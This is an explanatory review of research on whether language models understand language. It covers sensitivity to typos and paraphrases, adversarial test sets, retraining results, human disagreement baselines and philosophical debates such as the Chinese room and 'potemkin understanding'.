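Direct comparisons of people and models are rare. Belinkov and Bisk asked just one German speaker to translate one scrambled sentence. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), ten people looked at 100 texts with added typos for three seconds per sentence and reported whether they saw any. They noticed fewer typos in the words to which the model was most sensitive than in those to which it was least sensitive. People and models therefore react to different typos, so it is risky to assume that an error that causes problems for one will do so for the other. But the test measured whether people noticed typos, and readers can notice a typo without misunderstanding the text.

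*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) tested understanding more directly. Six people had to restore English sentences in which a program had replaced characters with similar-looking ones. Even when the program altered 80% of the characters, they recovered at least 93% of the text. They also made a few copying mistakes on unaltered sentences, so a human baseline should not be assumed to be 100%. The result supports the claim that people can read text containing look-alike characters, but it does not show how well they handle missing or misplaced letters.

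Other studies rely on earlier research for evidence of human performance. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) put survey questions to nine language models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families, with and without misspellings. Every model's answers shifted significantly under at least some of the misspellings, and the shifts tended to be larger in models further trained on human feedback. Tjuatja and colleagues describe such misspellings as known not to affect people, but they acknowledge that they collected no human answers to the misspelt questions. They cite a study of letter position in word recognition, which is clearly relevant to swapped letters but less clearly to replaced letters, or to scrambles such as "flnowolig" for "following".

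Tjuatja and colleagues themselves mention a case where such an assumption was wrong. Webson and Pavlick found that language models could do unexpectedly well with irrelevant or misleading instructions, and assumed that people could not. Their later experiment with people disproved this.

Models may now handle the most heavily scrambled text better than people do. *Word Form Matters* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 accurately reconstructed words after extreme scrambling. People probably could not read much of that text, but this is also a guess until someone tests people and models on the same sentences.

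### How far people agree about entailment

In these datasets, the only standard for correct entailment is what people typically infer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, studied how often people agree on these inferences. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets and asked fifty people per pair to mark on a sliding scale how likely the hypothesis was. After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

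If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve around the true answer. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held out ten ratings per pair, fitted a single curve and a mixture of several curves to the rest, and checked which better predicted the held-out ratings. Most pairs had one clear centre. But for 20% of pairs, the mixture had a second curve with more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra curves generally helped to predict the held-out ratings. People disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

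People's ratings varied more when the context was a paragraph instead of a sentence or a single word. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat this result as preliminary because longer texts also demand more attention.

The majority label is less stable than one would assume from accuracy scores. For pairs from Bowman and colleagues' corpus, the new raters' majority label matched the published one 79% of the time, while BERT trained on that corpus matched it 89% of the time. Part of the gap may come from converting the new raters' positions on a scale into three labels. BERT had also learned from thousands of labels produced by the same procedure as the published ones, so it could pick up conventions that the new raters did not know.

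This means that paraphrase tests count some verdicts as wrong when people themselves disagree about the answer. A paraphrase can also settle a disagreement. If "swatted" becomes "hit hard", raters who disagreed about the force will now agree, and a system that changes its verdict may be right to do so. These problems should affect Verma and colleagues' test less than most, because they removed pairs whose answer had changed and drew on early competitions, one of which produced RTE2, the dataset with the least disagreement of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's five. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) treats disagreement as a property of the population rather than a fault in the data. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes writing out the possible readings of an ambiguous pair before classifying it, which would also show whether a paraphrase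 had removed one of them.

### Whether people are consistent when the wording changes

Disagreement between people does not excuse a system that changes its answer when a sentence is paraphrased, because two raters may read "swat" differently and still each stick to their reading through every paraphrase. To compare systems with people on consistency, researchers would have to give the same person both wordings, far enough apart that they have forgotten the first, and count how often the verdict changes. No published study of entailment or visual question answering seems to have done this.

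The closest evidence comes from survey research, which shows that rewording affects people too. Tjuatja and colleagues list several known effects. People answer differently when asked whether something should be "forbidden" rather than "not allowed", although the two mean the same thing. They also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. These are opinion questions with no correct answer, so the effects may be smaller for questions of fact. People with firm opinions are less easily swayed. Similarly, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that a vision-language model's unstable answers were mostly its uncertain ones. But Tjuatja and colleagues found no link between uncertainty and sensitivity to these wording changes in seven of the nine models they tested.

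For some failures, the missing comparison with people hardly matters. A person looking at a pink tray would not call it green because the question says "colour" instead of "color". The comparison matters much more for entailment, where many pairs are hard to judge. On the pairs that Bowman and colleagues had checked, annotators agreed with the majority 89% of the time. If the other 11% were random slips, the same person would give different verdicts on two equivalent wordings about 20% of the time, but the rate would be zero if the disagreements came entirely from stable personal readings. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 changed 8% to 10% of their verdicts in Verma and colleagues' test, so they could be more or less consistent than a person.

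## What do these failures show about whether a model understands language?

The failures show that a high test score does not establish that a system understands language. A system that fails may still understand something, since people are sometimes inconsistent too and the better systems kept most of their answers when the wording changed. Paraphrase failures are more direct evidence about understanding than typo failures. Keeping the same answer proves little by itself, because a system can do so by missing a difference that matters.

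### The argument from brittleness

The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who understands a sentence responds in the same way to another sentence that means the same.
2. These systems often respond differently to sentences that mean the same.
3. So they do not understand the sentences.
4. They get high test scores all the same, so a high score does not show understanding.

Verma and colleagues rely on the first step when they say a model that understands language should make consistent predictions for inputs with the same meaning. They call robustness to paraphrase necessary for understanding, but perhaps not sufficient. They never take the third step. Their models' predictions stayed the same for the great majority of paraphrased inputs, and Verma and colleagues conclude only that there is room for improvement.

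In *Deep Learning*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) discusses a program that learned to play the Atari game Breakout and seemed to have discovered that digging a tunnel through the wall was a good strategy. A more advanced program of the same kind failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. Marcus infers that such programs have no concept of a wall or a paddle. For language, he cites Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. He concludes that the patterns these networks learn are more superficial than they first appear. Others made similar arguments in 2018 in reply to news reports that machines could now read and translate as well as people.

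The fourth step can hold even if the third fails. If some systems get high scores by exploiting cues in the test, we can't tell from a high score alone whether a system understands language, even if it does.

### How much a changed answer proves

As a strict rule, the first step is false of people, whose survey answers also shift with the wording. A more realistic version says that someone who understands will usually respond in the same way. A changed answer is then evidence against understanding, and its strength depends on how often someone who does understand would also change the answer. Let $C$ be a changed answer, $U$ understanding and $\bar U$ its absence. By Bayes' rule,

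$$\frac{P(U \mid C)}{P(\bar U \mid C)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\bar U)} \cdot \frac{P(C \mid U)}{P(C \mid \bar U)}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people change their answer to an easy question about a photograph for 1% of rewordings, and that a system matching surface cues does so for 20%. One changed answer then divides the odds that a model understands the question by 20. If people changed 10% of their verdicts on difficult entailment pairs, and the surface-matching system still changed 20%, one changed verdict would only halve the odds. An unchanged answer would multiply them by about 1.2 in the first case and 1.1 in the second.

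By this rule, the switch from "pink" to "green" over the spelling "colour" is probably much stronger evidence than a changed entailment verdict.

### Recognising a word and understanding it

When a typo causes a failure, the system may not have recognised the word, much as a person may be unable to read bad handwriting. Such a failure reveals little about how the system would have handled the word had it recognised it. The translation scores are consistent with this, since light noise in the German text lowered the subword system's score by about as much as losing the misspelt words would have.

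Recognition and comprehension overlap, though. A reader needs context to read "no the mneu" correctly in the restaurant complaint, and using context is part of understanding a text. But this test is indirect, and a system could pass it by learning common misspellings.

Every word in a good paraphrase is correctly spelt and usually familiar, so unrecognised words are a less likely cause of failure than they are with typos. A model can still fail to recognise a word in a paraphrase, as probably happened with "Which" in the system that Ribeiro and colleagues tested.

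Verma and colleagues describe a paraphrase as a special case of entailment, in which two sentences entail each other. Suppose a premise entails a hypothesis and someone rewords the premise. If entailment meant strict logical consequence, the new premise would have to entail the hypothesis too, and a system that accepted the paraphrase but denied this entailment would contradict itself.

In these datasets, however, entailment only means that the hypothesis probably follows, and probabilities can slip a little at each step. Let $P$ be the premise, $P'$ its paraphrase and $H$ the hypothesis. If $P$ makes both $H$ and $P'$ at least 90% likely, it makes the two together at least 80% likely. If $P'$ also makes $P$ at least 90% likely, then

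$$P(H \mid P') \ \ge\ 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$$

So a good paraphrase can weaken an inference somewhat but can't reverse a confident one. This is consistent with the few pairs that Verma and colleagues had to remove because an acceptable paraphrase had changed the answer.

### Stable answers without understanding

Some systems are stable because they ignore differences that matter. For example, meanChar ignores the order of letters. This fault is called overstability, and tests for it change the meaning while keeping most of the words.

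Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took premises from the training set of Bowman and colleagues' corpus and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase. For example, they changed "The man is holding a saxophone" to "The man is holding an electric guitar", and the corpus's conventions treat that pair as a contradiction. Crowd workers checked the 8,193 pairs. All the replacement words occurred in the training data, so unknown words cannot explain the errors.

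*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) changes word order instead. Models must judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, in pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". A program swapped words of the same type, a language model filtered out unnatural results, and five people judged each pair. Many of the true paraphrases in the Wikipedia part of the collection came from back-translation.

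Jia and Liang's added sentences also test for overstability. Their program replaces some of the question's words with opposites or similar names, invents an answer and combines the two into a statement. For a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution, it produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentences that answered the question.

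| Alteration | Systems | Ordinary test | Altered test | People on the altered test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word replaced | Three entailment systems | 85–88% | 52–66% | 94% |
| Words reordered (Quora questions) | BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 96% agreement with the majority |
| Misleading sentence added | Sixteen reading systems, average | 75.4 | 36.4 | 79.5 |

The last row gives scores for word overlap with the correct answer, counting the worst result from up to five added sentences.

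All three tests exposed a reliance on shared words. In 96.6% of the failures that Jia and Liang examined, the system took its answer from the added sentence. People took their answer from that sentence in only 27.3% of their new mistakes. The systems also did better on short questions. Changing one word of a short question can remove most of its resemblance to the added sentence, while a long question still shares many words with it.

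Glockner and colleagues show most clearly how this reliance can look like understanding. One of the systems they tested, ESIM, aligns and compares the words of the two sentences. It was right on 99.7% of pairs in which a synonym replaced a word, such as "joyful" for "happy", so a test with synonyms alone would have made it look almost perfect. But it was right on only 70% of pairs in one group of opposites, 21% of pairs with different ordinals, such as "fifth" and "16th", and 3% of pairs with different planets. Glockner and colleagues conclude that the systems probably didn't recognise the synonyms, and got those pairs right because the sentences shared so many other words.

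Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern. BERT scored 33.5% on the reordered Quora pairs, barely above the 31.3% that a program would score by calling every pair a paraphrase.

Good results on these tests would not show that a model understands language either. Contradictions make up 87.4% of Glockner and colleagues' pairs, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would beat every system they tested. For this reason, they warn against using the set as the main test. A simple program that looked up the two words in the dictionary WordNet scored 85.8%, about 20 points more than ESIM, and few people would say that such a program understands language. A convincing test has to require a model both to keep its answer for "joyful" and to change it for "sad".

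Newer designs alone did not remove the problem. *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018) reports 65.1% and 65.6% for two other systems on the one-word test. BERT, which had been trained on more than three billion words of general text, still failed on reordered sentences until it was trained on some. The large models of 2025 and 2026 have been trained on far more text, but these test sets have been public for at least seven years, so a high score could come partly from memorized answers. New sentences built by the same methods would be a better test.

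### What retraining repairs

Many of these failures shrink or disappear when researchers add altered examples to the training data. The system may have been able to learn the distinction all along and only lacked examples of it, or it may have learned to handle those particular alterations without learning the principle behind them. To find out which, researchers have to test the retrained system on different alterations that follow the same principle.

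Ribeiro and colleagues did not test whether retraining on their four replacement rules helped with changes that differed from the training examples, but Jia and Liang ran such a test with BiDAF. Training on added sentences raised its score under their usual attack from 34.8 to 70.4. They then put the misleading sentence at the beginning of the paragraph instead of the end and drew the fake answers from a different list. The retrained system scored 39.2, barely above the original system's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

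Glockner and colleagues' results suggest similarly narrow learning. ESIM was right on 40.2% of the contradictory word pairs that never appeared in a training contradiction, 70.6% of those that appeared one to four times, and 98.5% of those that appeared at least a hundred times. It learned mostly pair by pair which words exclude each other, whereas someone who knows that Mars and Venus are different planets doesn't need a separate lesson about Mars and Saturn.

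Other results fit better with a lack of training examples. In *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018) reversed who does what to whom, turning "A woman is using a large umbrella" into "A woman is being used by a large umbrella" and swapping people's names in factual claims. They tested ESIM, Decomposable Attention, which compares the words of two sentences while ignoring their order, and an early pre-trained Transformer from OpenAI.

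| System | Reversed passives, before | After retraining | Exchanged names, before | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 1% | 50% | 4% | 14% |
| ESIM | 1% | 98% | 3% | 62% |
| Transformer | 5% | 99% | 0% | 75% |

Before retraining, all three systems treated almost every reversal as if nothing had changed. Two of them could learn the difference, but no amount of data could teach it to Decomposable Attention, because its output does not depend on word order. Retraining can therefore show whether a failure comes from the training data or from the model's design.

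The reversed passives are a weak test because a system can score well on them without using the premise. Many of the sentences are absurd, and a classifier that saw only the hypothesis got 96% of them right. That classifier got only 16% right on the exchanged names, so the gains there are better evidence that the systems compared the two sentences, although there were only 69 such test pairs.

BERT's improvement on reordered questions also seems to come from more than answering "not a paraphrase" more often. After training on about 12,000 such pairs, its score rose from 33.5% to 85.0%, while its score on ordinary Quora pairs stayed at 90.5%. Answering "not a paraphrase" every time would have scored 68.7% on the reordered pairs. ESIM and Decomposable Attention rose to about 67%, and they could have done so mainly by giving that answer more often.

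Zhang and colleagues also tested whether this training carries over to other texts. They used DIIN, a much smaller network, and scored it from 0 to 100 on how well it ranked true paraphrases above false ones. On reordered Wikipedia sentences, DIIN scored 46.0 after training on ordinary questions only, 70.5 when the training included reordered Quora questions, and 92.9 when it included reordered Wikipedia sentences. So about half of the benefit carried over to different subject matter. The same kind of program swapped the words in both sets, though, so the experiment does not test a new kind of alteration.

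Needing examples does not by itself show that a model lacks understanding, because people need them too, though they need fewer. Marcus defines a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, and points out that a person can use the word immediately, whereas the networks of 2018 had no way to learn from a definition. That contrast has weakened, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists learning from material in the prompt as an ability of current models.

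### What "understanding" means

Some philosophical objections to machine understanding do not depend on brittleness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which describes the field as deeply divided, traces them to John Searle's Chinese room of 1980. In this thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions fluently by following a rule book. Because the person understands neither the questions nor the answers, Searle concludes that manipulating symbols is not enough for meaning.

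Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this reasoning to language models in 2020. In their version, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually replies in place of one of the people. It has never seen the things the words refer to, so Bender and Koller argue that it has not learned what they mean. They expect the octopus to fail when someone describes a new emergency and needs advice.

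Such a failure would reveal the octopus's ignorance, which comes from having no contact with coconuts or bears. The octopus would still lack that contact if its answers were perfectly consistent. Someone who accepts this argument will therefore not decide that a language model understands language because it becomes robust to paraphrases. The argument applies less directly to visual question answering systems, because their training connects words with pictures.

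Defenders of language models reply that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. Piantadosi and Hill, for example, argue that a model can capture important parts of meaning through a concept's role, which is how it relates to other concepts. In response, *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that human concepts get their roles partly from perception, action and shared norms. When a person says that Paris is the capital of France, the facts about France can prove the person wrong. On the paper's view, a language model only handles sentences and never uses them to make claims about the world.

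*Language Models Model Language* (2025) rejects the demand for grounding because that demand comes from particular linguistic theories. It argues that language models are imperfect because they model only language, not because they fail to model it.

Brittleness is more of a problem for these defenders than for their opponents. If a word's meaning consists of its relations to other words, as the defenders hold, then a system that does not treat Mars and Venus as different planets lacks part of the meaning of "planet". Better results on such tests also support the defenders' view, though Searle can dismiss them.

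Other writers take a position between full understanding and none. *Six misconceptions about large language models* credits current models with substantial "functional understanding in bounded domains", based on their ability to generalise and to reason in several steps. It adds that they lack a body, continuous learning and the stable internal state that human-like understanding would require. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar proposal by Yildirim and Paul, who say the models have "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions. Goddu and colleagues reply that the models know nothing at all in the human sense. Part of this disagreement is about what "know" means, which paraphrase tests cannot settle.

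Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggested in 2023 that there may be different modes of understanding, suited to different problems. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a framework with explicit standards for understanding. On an ability-based account, a machine understands if it behaves appropriately and succeeds on tests, while a model-based account also requires suitable internal representations of the world.

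Changed answers are direct evidence against the abilities that the first account requires, and the evidence is stronger when the changes are more frequent or more serious. The second account requires an internal model of the world, and changed answers are only indirect evidence about what happens inside the network. Studies of a network's internal vectors come closer to the evidence this account needs. In one such study, Llama2-7B often recovered a misspelt word in its middle layers. Even these results show only that the network identified a word, which is far weaker than showing that it has a model of the world.

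### Correct definitions and faulty use

If we judge understanding by ability, we still have to decide which tests to trust. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that an exam designed for people may not work for a machine. An exam for people can be short because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake.

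They formalise this by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people may have. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions $S$ for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

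A person who answers all the keystone questions in $S$ correctly must have understood the concept. We can safely infer the same of a language model only if every way it could misunderstand the concept is also a way a person could. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the legend, for cases where a model answers the keystone questions correctly but still misunderstands the concept.

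This is a stronger basis for the fourth step of the argument from brittleness, and it answers the objection that people make mistakes too. The number of mistakes a machine makes matters less than whether they fit the human pattern that gives the test its value. A person who reads "What color is the tray?" and answers "pink" can be trusted to give the same answer when the word is spelled "colour", so an exam for people would not need to ask both.

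Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They were wrong about whether an example fit the concept about 27% of the time, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing between two answers. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

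A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions and pass exams without deep understanding. If so, giving a correct definition does not prove understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection with a further analysis in which a model passed only if it also classified several examples correctly. Later answers were only modestly better under this stricter test. But they did not report giving people the same tasks, and relied instead on examples of mistakes that, in their judgment, nobody who understood the concept would make.

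They also asked models to produce examples and later judge them. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases. The rate was under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. In a more automated test, models wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers. o3-mini's grade differed from the expected one about a third of the time, and the rate across all models was 31%.

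Mancoridis and colleagues call the result of the automatic test a lower bound on misunderstanding, because when the answer and the grade conflict, one of them must be wrong. This counts every slip as a misunderstanding. In their illustration, a model correctly works out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then fails to confirm it. A tired person who understands family trees could make the same mistake.
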